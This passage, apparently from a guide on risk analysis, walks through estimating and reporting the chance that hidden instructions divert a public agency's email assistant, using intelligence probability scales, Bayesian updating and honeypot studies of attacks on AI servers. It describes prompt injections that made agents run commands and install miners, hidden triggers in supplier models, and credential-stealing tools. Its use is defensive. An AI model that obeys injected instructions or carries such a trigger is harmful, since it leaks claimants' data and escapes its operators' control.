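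Commercial and institutional loyalties more closely match the pressures on the agency's analyst, whose director has to deliver savings. For *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people trained in assessing witnesses to evaluate an abuse case, and told each which side had hired them. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the witness than those working for the other side. Using analysis of competing hypotheses made no significant difference. In the earlier work Otzipka and Volbert reviewed, some studies found that the method reduced confirmation bias in laypeople or helped participants judge which evidence was most informative, but several found no benefit for experienced analysts.

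Karvetski and Mandel (2023) noted in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that early tests gave participants numerical evidence they could assume was perfectly accurate. Analysts have to deal with doubtful press reports and vendors' claims. There is no obvious reason why a method that fails to help with accurate evidence would do better with uncertain evidence, but it might. The matrix is still a sensible way to list rival explanations and leave a record that a colleague can check, but analysts should not rank the explanations by counting its cells.

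### Asking experts for the inputs

Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect the judgements the analyst needs, whichever method they use. The analyst picks people for their different knowledge, such as an engineer who runs the logs, a fraud investigator and a press officer. They all receive the same definition of the event and the same evidence. Each privately gives a low figure, a high figure and a best guess, with reasons. The analyst circulates the answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ. Each expert then privately revises their figures, and the analyst combines them.

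Experts usually find it easier to give points in a range than to choose the shape of a gamma distribution. *Gamma prior distribution selection for Bayesian analysis of failure rate and reliability* gives a procedure for converting an engineer's percentiles into a gamma distribution. In the example, an expert who thought the rate was equally likely to be above or below 0.0045, with a 5% chance of being above 0.038, would be describing the starting distribution with shape 0.5 and weight 50.

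In elicitation, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so their "90% certain" range misses the truth much more than a tenth of the time. They also tend to stay close to the first number they hear, so the analyst should not mention 0.027 before asking about the gates. In some procedures, analysts test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. That is hard to do here because no rates of attack on government AI are known, and skill at estimating other quantities, such as the number of stolen mailboxes, may not carry over.

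The way the analyst divides up a question can also change the answer. In two experiments, undergraduates judged the chance of a terrorist attack either as a whole or separately for al-Qaeda and for everyone else. The separate judgements added up to 2.4 times the single one. An analyst who separately estimates the chance of injections by fraudsters, foreign states and pranksters, then adds the estimates, may inflate the total in a similar way. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can make the result too low, because people are reluctant to say that a step is almost certain. If the analyst had split the reporting process into six gates instead of four and given each extra gate a probability of 0.7, the reporting probability would have halved to 0.013 without any new evidence.

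Combining several people's estimates usually improves accuracy, but by less than it may seem to. In the trial with the four tribes, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and also averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts cut it by 61% in total. Averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers. Unlike averaging random numbers, though, averaging the analysts' estimates improved the ranking of the four tribes.

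Averages can also hide a disagreement that the director ought to know about. Suppose three experts put the chance that staff notice an attack at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average is 0.33, close to the figure the analyst already had. The calculation gives an estimate of 0.0085 with the lowest answer and 0.0048 with the highest, and the analyst can then ask what the engineer who said 0.6 knows about the logs. If all three experts have read the same two vendor reports, any agreement among them adds little evidence, and no method of combining their answers will correct an error in those reports.

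### The charge of false precision

A sceptical colleague could object that the whole estimate is guesswork stated with unjustified precision, and that even the weight of 50 system-years is a subjective choice. An official who sees "0.0065" may reasonably assume it is a measurement. The analyst could also adjust the inputs, perhaps unintentionally, until the answer looked right.

A judgement in words depends on the same inputs as a numerical estimate but leaves them unstated. A programme manager who calls the risk low because nobody has reported an attack is assuming that most successful attacks would have become public. If a head of security says that an attack is a matter of time, they are assuming a high rate of attacks without giving a figure. Both are still guessing, and others cannot challenge their numbers unless they are written down.

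That reply is right about the hidden inputs, but it doesn't make the visible ones any better. It also assumes that analysts publish the ranges along with the central figure and are willing to change an input when somebody challenges it. If they don't, the calculation makes a guess look more reliable than it is, and plain words would be more honest. The analyst should keep 0.0065 in the working papers so that others can check the arithmetic, and tell colleagues that the chance of a successful attack on one such assistant in a year is probably below 1%, but could be several times higher.

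## Stating likelihood and confidence to decision-makers

The benefits agency's director may read only one paragraph of the analyst's work, so the analyst has to explain there how likely a successful attack is, how good the evidence is, and whether waiting would improve the evidence. Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to do this with scales made up of a few standard words. Other public bodies can borrow these scales, although the scales work poorly for rare events.

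### The US and British scales

US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has two sets of seven terms for the same ranges of probability. Analysts who mix the sets must add a note explaining that the terms are equivalent. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

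| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
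| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

American analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while British analysts call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. An agency that borrows a scale therefore has to say which one it is using.

Neither scale separates small probabilities well. The analyst's estimate for the agency's assistant, about 0.6% in a year, is below the lowest American band. It counts as a "remote chance" in Britain, but so does 5%, which is eight times as high. The analyst's most pessimistic inputs gave about 7%, which falls in a gap between two British bands. For the minister responsible for all 500 assistants, the analyst averaged over the possible rates instead of treating the central estimate as certain. This gave about a 63%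 chance of at least one successful attack, which is "likely" on both scales. The analyst should therefore state how many systems the word applies to and put the numerical probability beside the word.

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Officials also defend vague wording by arguing that precise probabilities could bias analysts or the people they advise. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser objected in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) that researchers had rarely tested such claims rigorously.

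ODNI requires analysts to choose a term, note the causes of their uncertainty, state any assumption that a judgement depends on, and explain what would follow if that assumption were wrong. For the email assistant, the assumption is the starting rate, which the analyst took from other kinds of attack. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, so the analyst could not just tell the director that nobody can know. In Britain, PHIA asks analysts to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions.

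### How people misread probability words

In 1951, US intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of those officials, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in their probability words. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other terms.

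A table of definitions only partly solves the problem. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which has its own scale of likelihood words. The volunteers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence included the numerical range. The tendency to interpret likelihoods as closer to 50% matters most for rare events. If the director took "remote chance" to mean 15%, that would be more than 20 times the analyst's estimate.

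The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried stating likelihood numerically in 1976, after its leaders asked why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that analysts added a percentage to show how probable a judgement was and a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the source material. The agency surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. DIA kept the percentages in one of its main product lines and dropped the letters. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence of what readers in general wanted, and it didn't test whether the percentages or letters helped them understand the judgements.

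Analysts can also distort a judgement before anyone reads it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, notes that political psychologists often find such officials too certain, while other scholars argue that professional cultures that discourage risk make them too cautious. An analyst who fears being blamed for a missed attack might choose a stronger word than the evidence supports and describe that choice as prudent.

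### What confidence levels measure

The agencies have had more trouble with confidence than with likelihood. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, studied the problem using information up to April 2019, in a paper later released by ODNI (2024). They found that the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria for each. All gave most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving the analyst.

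Senior officials complained that they could not follow sentences that stated both confidence and likelihood. ODNI banned such sentences in 2015, but the university's researchers found that disagreement continued and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default for most reports. The current directive still does not define the three confidence levels. The researchers offered four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave it alone.

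PHIA has British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain, how that affects the judgement and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. This statement would be more useful to the director than the rating, because "low" could mean that sources are poor, that the subject is changing quickly, or both.

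Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, proposed splitting confidence into parts that affect decisions in different ways.

**Reliability of the available evidence** is the extent to which a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor can tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a disease because it is rare, or because a long series of tests found no sign of it. The benefits agency's analyst is closer to the doctor who has run no tests, because the estimate depends mostly on the borrowed starting rate. Evidence on whether criminals can fool face checks is more reliable, because prosecutors in several countries have brought cases.

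In classical decision theory, this kind of reliability does not directly affect a decision. A director who wanted only to minimise the average loss would treat a guessed 0.6% like a well-supported one. But people have to deal with the agency to get their benefits, and the director may have to justify exposing their files to a new risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser point to the same concern in criminal courts, where jurors need sound evidence of guilt as well as a strong belief in it.

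**The range of reasonable opinion** is how far well-informed people could disagree about the right estimate. In the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team estimated a 95% chance that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, estimated 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that counterterrorism staff had grown confident after recent successes, whereas he remembered the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons.

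Opinions about the email assistant vary much more. A sceptic impressed by how well ordinary phishing works might start from a rate of 0.001 successful attacks a year, while a red-team member who has diverted several assistants might start from 0.1. But estimates can vary widely even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists who run detailed simulations can reach quite different results because they use different models. Likewise, two engineers could test the same image-recognition system thoroughly and still disagree about how often an enemy would try to fool it.

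**Responsiveness to new information** is how much the analyst expects the judgement to change given time and money for more work. It depends on what the agency can find out before it has to decide. A trial of the email assistant with full logs could change the estimate considerably within months. Further testing might barely change the estimate for a hidden trigger in a model bought from a supplier, because ordinary tests can miss it. An analyst might have low confidence in both judgements but advise a trial only for the assistant.

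### Whether to wait or act

More study is worth waiting for only if the results could change the decision and their value outweighs the harm from delay. When US officials first told Obama about the Abbottabad compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find other ways to learn who lived there. By spring 2011 they had exhausted the feasible ones without identifying the occupants, and every further week increased the chance that the occupants would leave or discover that they were being watched. The evidence was still circumstantial, but waiting would no longer improve it, and Obama ordered the raid.

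In 2007 President Bush faced the opposite situation. Analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar was meant for a weapons programme, but the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb. They could keep gathering information with little downside, and Bush decided not to strike. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

The benefits agency's position is more like Bush's, provided that it limits what the assistant can do during a trial. During a delay, caseworkers would have to keep reading all the mail themselves, and urgent messages might wait longer. A trial in one office would reduce these problems and provide the missing logs. But if a supplier's model might contain a hidden trigger, the director gains little by waiting for a better estimate. It would be more useful to decide which records the model may access and whether the supplier is trustworthy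 enough.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials make these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions, including whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They randomly varied the stated probability and each of the three parts of confidence. The officials were told whether more study could change the analysts' view, and this affected their willingness to delay about twice as much as it affected any of their other answers, such as whether they supported the action.

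Officials were most willing to delay when more study could change the analysts' view, with average scores of 5.2 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more study was unlikely to help, the average fell to 4.3 if the analysts largely agreed, but only to 5.0 if they disagreed. The director should be wary of that last reaction, because a disagreement that no available study will settle is a poor reason to postpone the decision, though it may justify limiting the assistant's permissions. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against applying the size of these effects to real decisions, which involve pressures that a survey cannot reproduce.

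### Low confidence is not low likelihood

When Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on the al-Kibar reactor, he had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But he could offer that judgement only with "low confidence", because analysts had not found the programme's other parts, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel. Anyone who took "low confidence" to mean "probably not" would have misunderstood him.

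Near-certainty and low confidence can go together when background knowledge is strong and direct evidence is thin. Hayden's certainty came from general knowledge about what a secret reactor of that kind would be for. The National Intelligence University's researchers would object to that pairing. In their paper, they invent an example in which analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in the judgement, and they call it nonsensical. They have a point about a specific event on a specific day, since it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure without good evidence.

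For attacks on government AI, the more common combination is a small chance with low confidence. This means that the chance looks small but the analyst has had little opportunity to check, though the director could easily hear it as doubly reassuring. Such an estimate can also rise much further than it can fall. It might drop from 0.6% to 0.4% if further study finds nothing, but it could rise many times over if the agency finds in its own logs that the assistant has been following instructions from outsiders.

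### Britain's assessment of AI and cyber attacks

On 7 May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast for businesses and public bodies. The forecast is mostly about attackers who use AI as a tool, but one of its main judgements is about attacks on AI systems. As organisations connect AI to their data and other systems, NCSC wrote, "Threat actors will almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector." It listed direct and indirect prompt injection, exploiting software flaws and attacking through suppliers as techniques that already work.

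NCSC used the PHIA yardstick and reproduced it near the beginning, so a reader can look up "almost certainly" and find that it means 95% or more. That figure doesn't give the benefits agency a likelihood for its own assistant, because the judgement covers AI systems across Britain. A single exploited system would make it true, even if the chance for any particular system were small. The agency's head of security could therefore quote NCSC accurately and still mislead the director about the assistant.

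The assessment is far less clear about its evidence. NCSC describes its sources only by type (classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources) and doesn't link any of them to a particular judgement. It gives no confidence ratings, although PHIA's framework includes them. NCSC could rate its confidence without revealing sources it has good reason to protect. As it is, readers can't tell whether the judgement about attacks on AI systems rests on observed attacks, laboratory tests or the general observation that attackers exploit whatever they can reach.

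The wording is also inconsistent about uncertainty in places. NCSC judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated advanced cyber attacks by 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of about 25% to 35%. The next sentence says without qualification that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." A reader who remembers only that sentence won't know that it has roughly a one in three chance of being wrong.

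NCSC has since published a successor that looks ahead to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and has kept using the yardstick. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged AI "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed and scale. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, was less careful when launching the review in November 2026. He warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, a phrase that isn't on the yardstick. A speech doesn't have to follow the rules for an assessment, but officials are more likely to remember the speech. Martin's (2026) report of it, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but not yet a matching rise in attackers' use of them.

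### The US review of sector risk assessments

An executive order of October 2023 gave US agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and government facilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined all 17 assessments. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), checks whether the agencies estimated the likelihood of attacks but makes no estimate of its own.

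| What GAO looked for | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| How the agency made its assessment | 15 complete, 2 partial |
| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 complete |
| Potential risks, including their likelihood | 16 partial, 1 missing |
| Level of risk, combining likelihood and harm | None complete |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 complete, 1 missing |
| Which measure addresses which risk | 7 partial, 10 missing |

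Only one assessment stated how likely its risks were. The agencies had therefore recommended protective measures without working out which dangers were most probable, so nobody could use the assessments to decide which measures to fund first.

Officials said they left out likelihood because they had little time, AI was changing quickly, and historical data was limited. The benefits agency's analyst would recognise these reasons. The guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also hadn't asked them for likelihood. Limited data is a good reason to give a wide range with low confidence, but officials still need some estimate of likelihood to decide how much to spend.

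GAO's own wording could also mislead agencies. In one passage, GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability". An agency that followed this definition might report a high likelihood because testers can divert its assistant, without considering whether criminals would try. Elsewhere, GAO describes likelihood as the probability of an event occurring, which is what the director wants to know.

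GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance and share it with every agency involved. DHS agreed, and planned to finish by 31 March 2025. In July 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open. DHS had told GAO that agencies could not prepare any new sector assessments until the government completed a wider review of infrastructure policy, which a March 2025 executive order began. The estimated completion date is now 31 March 2027, so the official record may lack these likelihoods for more than three years after the first assessments.

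### A model judgement and a bad one

For the benefits agency's director, the analyst could write:

> There is a remote chance (under 5%) that an outsider's hidden instructions will make the assistant leak data or take an unauthorised action within a year of launch. The best estimate is below 1%, but the true figure could be several times higher. Confidence in this judgement is low because it rests mainly on rates for other kinds of attack. Nobody has publicly reported a case among 500 similar assistants, but most successful attacks would probably stay hidden, and testers have diverted similar assistants. A three-month trial with full logs could change this estimate, as could giving the assistant access to payment records. The estimate excludes false summaries.

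The analyst states the likelihood first because the director may stop reading there, and puts the probability range next to the word so that nobody has to look it up. The analyst mentions both the testers' successes and the lack of reported incidents because the head of security and the programme manager will each bring up one of them.

A bad version might use much of the same evidence:

| Bad wording | What is wrong with it |
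|---|---|
| "Attacks on government AI are a serious and growing threat." | It names no event, system or period, so nothing could prove it wrong. |
| "There is a real possibility that the assistant could be compromised." | "Real possibility" is on neither scale. "Compromised" might mean one false summary or thousands of stolen files. |
| "We assess with low confidence that a breach is unlikely." | It puts confidence and likelihood in one sentence. "Unlikely" also means at least 20% on either scale, about 30 times the analyst's estimate. |
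| "No public body has ever suffered such an attack." | The analyst knows only that nobody has publicly reported one. |
| "The annual rate is 0.0065." | It looks like a measurement, and the director can't see that it depends on a borrowed starting rate. |
| "The agency should keep the matter under review." | It doesn't tell the director what to look for, or whether a trial would help. |

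## Updating the judgement as evidence arrives

The benefits agency's director has been told that the chance of a successful attack within a year is remote, and that confidence in this estimate is low. New evidence may arrive within weeks. For example, a researcher might divert another AI assistant in a demonstration on stage, or a security company might announce a wave of attacks. The analyst should decide beforehand how much each kind of news would change the estimate.

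### Indicators set in advance

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) advises analysts to name in advance the events that would change their minds, because those events are then harder to explain away. Writing the list down also helps prevent people from reading too much into events, since a head of security who expects an attack can find confirmation in almost any news story.

Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a training course for analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observable events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing they indicate was happening. In the agency's calculation, a good indicator has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Many events that feel like warnings are poor indicators because they would happen anyway.

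The analyst's list starts from a 37% probability that the high rate of 0.02 successful attacks per system-year is correct, rather than the low rate of 0.001. That was the probability after two years with no public reports of attacks.

| Event in the next year | Direction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the high rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers divert another similar assistant | Barely up | 1.05 | 39% |
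| A security vendor reports attacks but names no victim | Slightly up | 1.2 | 42% |
| A private firm using the same product confirms a successful attack | Up | 3 | 64% |
| One of the 500 public bodies confirms a successful attack | Strongly up | 15 | 90% |
| A well-designed search of 50 assistants' logs finds nothing | Down | 0.47 | 22% |

The first three ratios are judgements that a colleague could dispute, and the last two are calculated. The ratio for an attack on a private firm is as high as 3 because criminals who have learned to make money from a product can turn to the agencies that use it. It is no higher because firms far outnumber public bodies, so a firm might well be attacked even if the rate for government assistants is low.

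RAND found that US intelligence agencies had made little effort to check whether structured techniques improve their analysis, so a list of indicators may not make the estimate more accurate. But the list does let a colleague check whether the analyst did what they promised to do.

### A third year of the example

The 500 assistants now run for another year, which adds 500 system-years. At the high rate they would suffer about ten successful attacks, and with a reporting probability of 0.027 the analyst would expect 0.27 public reports. At the low rate there would be half an attack on average and 0.0135 expected reports. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly one report is the expected number multiplied by e to the power of minus that number. If one confirmed case appears, the likelihood ratio is therefore

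(0.27 × e^(−0.27)) ÷ (0.0135 × e^(−0.0135)) ≈ 0.206 ÷ 0.0133 ≈ 15

After one public case, the odds of 0.60 to 1 become about 9 to 1, so the probability of the high rate rises from 37% to 90%. Another year without a report instead multiplies the odds by 0.77, which lowers the probability only from 37% to 32%. One case moves the estimate much further than one year without a report because, at the low rate, the analyst would wait 74 years on average for a case to become public.

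The jump to 90% sounds more alarming than it should, because the calculation allows only two rates. With the gamma distribution, which allows any rate, the mean rises from 0.0065 to (0.5 + 1) ÷ (50 + 40.5), or about 0.017. The director's single assistant would then have slightly less than a 2% chance of suffering a successful attack in a year. The analyst would still call this a remote chance, but could no longer put the best estimate below 1%.

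### False reports

This calculation assumes that every public report is true, but an agency might blame an attacker for the model's own mistake, or a newspaper might mistake an authorised test for a breach. If false reports arrive at 0.2 a year and the analyst cannot tell them from true ones, the expected number of reports a year is 0.47 at the high rate and 0.2135 at the low rate. One report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 and leaves the probability of the high rate near 50%. At the low rate, about 94% of reports would be false.

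Checking a report is therefore well worth the effort. Suppose the analyst asks the affected body for the original message and the assistant's logs, and this removes nine in ten false reports without rejecting any true ones. A report that passes the checks has a ratio of about 6.7 and raises the probability to 80%. The ratio for silence stays at 0.77, because false reports are equally likely to be absent at either rate.

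Records of attacks on AI services already include a good deal of activity that may be harmless. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes 91,403 "attack sessions" that the security company recorded between October 2025 and January 2026, using decoys that imitate Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. One of the two campaigns it found involved trying to make servers contact outside addresses. GreyNoise described those behind it as "Probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people who find flaws for a reward).

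*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that someone tried to create a model with a built-in instruction to send users' data to an outside address. The address belonged to a domain reserved for examples, so the data could not have reached a thief. The attempt was therefore more likely a test of whether the server would accept the instruction than an attempted theft.

### When reporting improves

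A new reporting law could change the numbers even if attackers behaved the same. Suppose a law raises the chance that staff report an attack they have recognised from 0.6 to 0.9, and the chance that the report becomes public from 0.3 to 0.6. The reporting probability triples to 0.081. A third year with no public reports then has a likelihood ratio of 0.46 instead of 0.77, and lowers the probability of the high rate to 22% instead of 32%.

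Reports may also rise after such a law even if attacks don't. If three public reports appeared in the year before the law and nine in the year after, the best estimate for each year is about 111 successful attacks (3 ÷ 0.027 and 9 ÷ 0.081). An official who compared only the number of reports would conclude that attacks had tripled.

To judge whether a rise in reports reflects more attacks or a new reporting law, the analyst can compare organisations that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. If reports rise only among the first group, the law is the likelier explanation. A growing share of minor incidents also suggests better reporting, since serious ones were already more likely to become known. The analyst should sort the reports by the date of the attack, because the law may prompt organisations to disclose old cases.

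A law with a short deadline can also produce more false reports, because organisations have to report before they finish investigating. If false reports tripled as well, to 0.6 a year, the analyst would expect 1.4 reports a year at the high rate and 0.64 at the low rate. A single unverified report would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so it would barely change the judgement.

### Counting one incident several times

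News outlets and public bodies widely repeated GreyNoise's figure. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) changed GreyNoise's "sessions" to "attack attempts" in its headline. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* and TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* covered the same data. An analyst who found all four publications, including GreyNoise's own, would still have only one company's observations.

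Even the original total overstates the number of attackers, because two internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%. They mostly sent simple messages, such as a greeting or a question about the number of US states, probably to find out which model would answer.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) classes it as a type of double-counting. It can badly distort a calculation that multiplies ratios. If one of the 500 agencies confirmed a single attack and the analyst counted three news stories about it as three attacks, the calculated probability of the high rate would be above 99.9% instead of 90%.

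Separate observations of one campaign are harder to handle. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports that its sensors picked up probing of Ollama servers, "corroborating and extending" the campaign that GreyNoise had found. GreyNoise had written that its own data corroborated the findings of another company, Defused. These observations make it more likely that the probing took place, but they are still evidence of one campaign. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers an operation that hijacked exposed AI services, and an analyst would need to compare dates and addresses before counting it separately.

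The simplest way to avoid counting an incident twice is to keep one entry per incident, with the victim, the date of the attack and the earliest source. Later coverage goes into the same entry, where it can correct the details or strengthen the evidence that the incident happened without adding to the count.

### Vivid demonstrations and withdrawn reports

Heuer warns that vivid, personal evidence influences people more than statistics that may be better evidence. Twenty years after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer, radiologists who examined lung X-rays every day had the lowest smoking rate among doctors. Doctors were more likely to smoke the further their specialty was from the lungs, although they all knew the statistics.

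An analyst who watches a live demonstration of someone diverting an email assistant may react in the same way. The starting rate already accounts for the possibility of such attacks, and researchers would keep finding them whether criminals succeeded often or rarely. A larger ratio is justified if the demonstration was unexpected, for example because it got past the mail-server rules that the agency relies on.

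News of real attackers can also lead assessors to change an estimate too much. GreyNoise's findings showed that somebody was looking for exposed model servers on a large scale, and *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article about them, said "This changes the calculus." But the findings contained no sign that anyone had hidden instructions in a public body's mail, so they should barely change the benefits agency's estimate.

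People can keep an impression after the evidence for it has been discredited. In one experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. Even after the researchers told them this, many still believed they were good or bad at the task.

If a confirmed case later turns out to be a caseworker's mistake, the analyst should recalculate from the written record rather than just lower the 90% estimate slightly. The third year then counts as one with no confirmed cases, and the probability of the high rate is 32%, lower than it was before the case was reported.

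### Evidence that has aged

Evidence about an AI system can become outdated when the supplier replaces the model, even if the product keeps its name. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind automated attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. A past successful attack may therefore overstate the current danger. The new model may also have abilities that the old one lacked, in which case the danger may be greater than a past failed attack suggests.

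Attackers' tools can change even faster. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) records a program that searches AI servers for passwords and access keys. A second version appeared three days later, with added code to steal credentials from Microsoft's Azure cloud and list what runs on a server cluster.

For the benefits agency, a change in permissions matters more than a new model. Suppose that 400 of the 500 assistants could only summarise mail and draft replies during the first two years, and their owners now let them update claimants' records. Their clean record comes from a period when criminals had little reason to attack them. If the analyst discards it, only 200 system-years remain, and the mean estimate rises from 0.0065 to 0.5 ÷ (50 + 5.4), or about 0.009. This small rise understates the change in threat, so the analyst should also reconsider the starting rate of 0.01.

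For each piece of evidence, the analyst should record the date and the model's version and permissions at the time. The analyst should review the evidence whenever the version or permissions change, and at least once a year in case a supplier has changed the model without announcing it.

### What decoys have recorded

Researchers can set up decoy systems, or honeypots, instead of waiting for victims to report attacks. A decoy has no real users, so any contact with it is suspicious, and its owner records everything. This avoids most of the problem of unreported attacks, though the owner still has to recognise an attack and publish the result.

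Researchers have begun to run decoys that imitate AI services. Elzer and colleagues put two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network from June to September 2026. They also summarise HIVE-AI, an earlier decoy at a single site. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a server that one researcher exposed for about a month. The last column below gives each total per decoy per day.

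| Study | Design | Recorded | Requests per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-AI | One site, five AI services, 20 days | 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses | 830 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | One server, 14 services, eight weeks | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 430 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Four decoys of Ollama, 84 days | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | 870 |
| Kaspersky | One server, a month | More than 113,000 requests from thousands of addresses | 3,800 |

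Most of this traffic was not an attack. About 79% of the requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded were only queries about what software or models the server had. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's study, 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Only 23% of the requests in Kaspersky's account were aimed at AI. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports tens of thousands of similar probes between February and June 2026, none of which included an attempt to exploit a flaw. An analyst should count probes separately from attacks, because probes show interest in AI services but no attempt to make one misbehave.

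Request counts also depend heavily on the decoy. Elzer and colleagues' two simpler decoys received more than twice as many requests as the two more realistic ones, although about the same number of addresses contacted each pair. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the study's total.

A small part of the traffic was clearly hostile. Elzer and colleagues recorded attempts to read stored passwords and to install software that mines cryptocurrency. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's study, three addresses sent 601 requests carrying the program that steals access keys. All three addresses identified their software in the same unusual way, so one operator may have controlled them, though different people could have been using the same tool.

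Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* is closer to the agency's concern because it reports prompt injections against AI agents. The attackers tried to make the agents run commands on the servers hosting them, and when they succeeded, they installed mining software. However, Wiz gives no totals, and the injection it prints is its own reconstruction. The company also sells tools for detecting such attacks. The analyst's list classes this as a vendor's claim with no named victim, which has a ratio of 1.2.

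None of these studies used decoys that imitated an assistant reading a public body's mail. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but their decoys had no language model behind them and read no messages on anyone's behalf. They also saw nobody use the decoys to attack third parties, whereas Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who hijacked Zenity's decoys between March and May 2026 to run hacking tools. The absence of an attack from a decoy's records may depend more on the decoy's design than on what attackers are doing.

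Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave. Hammouchi and Lenzini's server gave prepared answers in milliseconds, when a real model would need seconds, and could not answer a question that required reasoning. *Say Shibboleth* cites an automated attack tool that correctly identified freely available decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% without them. A lack of recorded attacks on a decoy is therefore weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service than about a criminal running a crude scanner.

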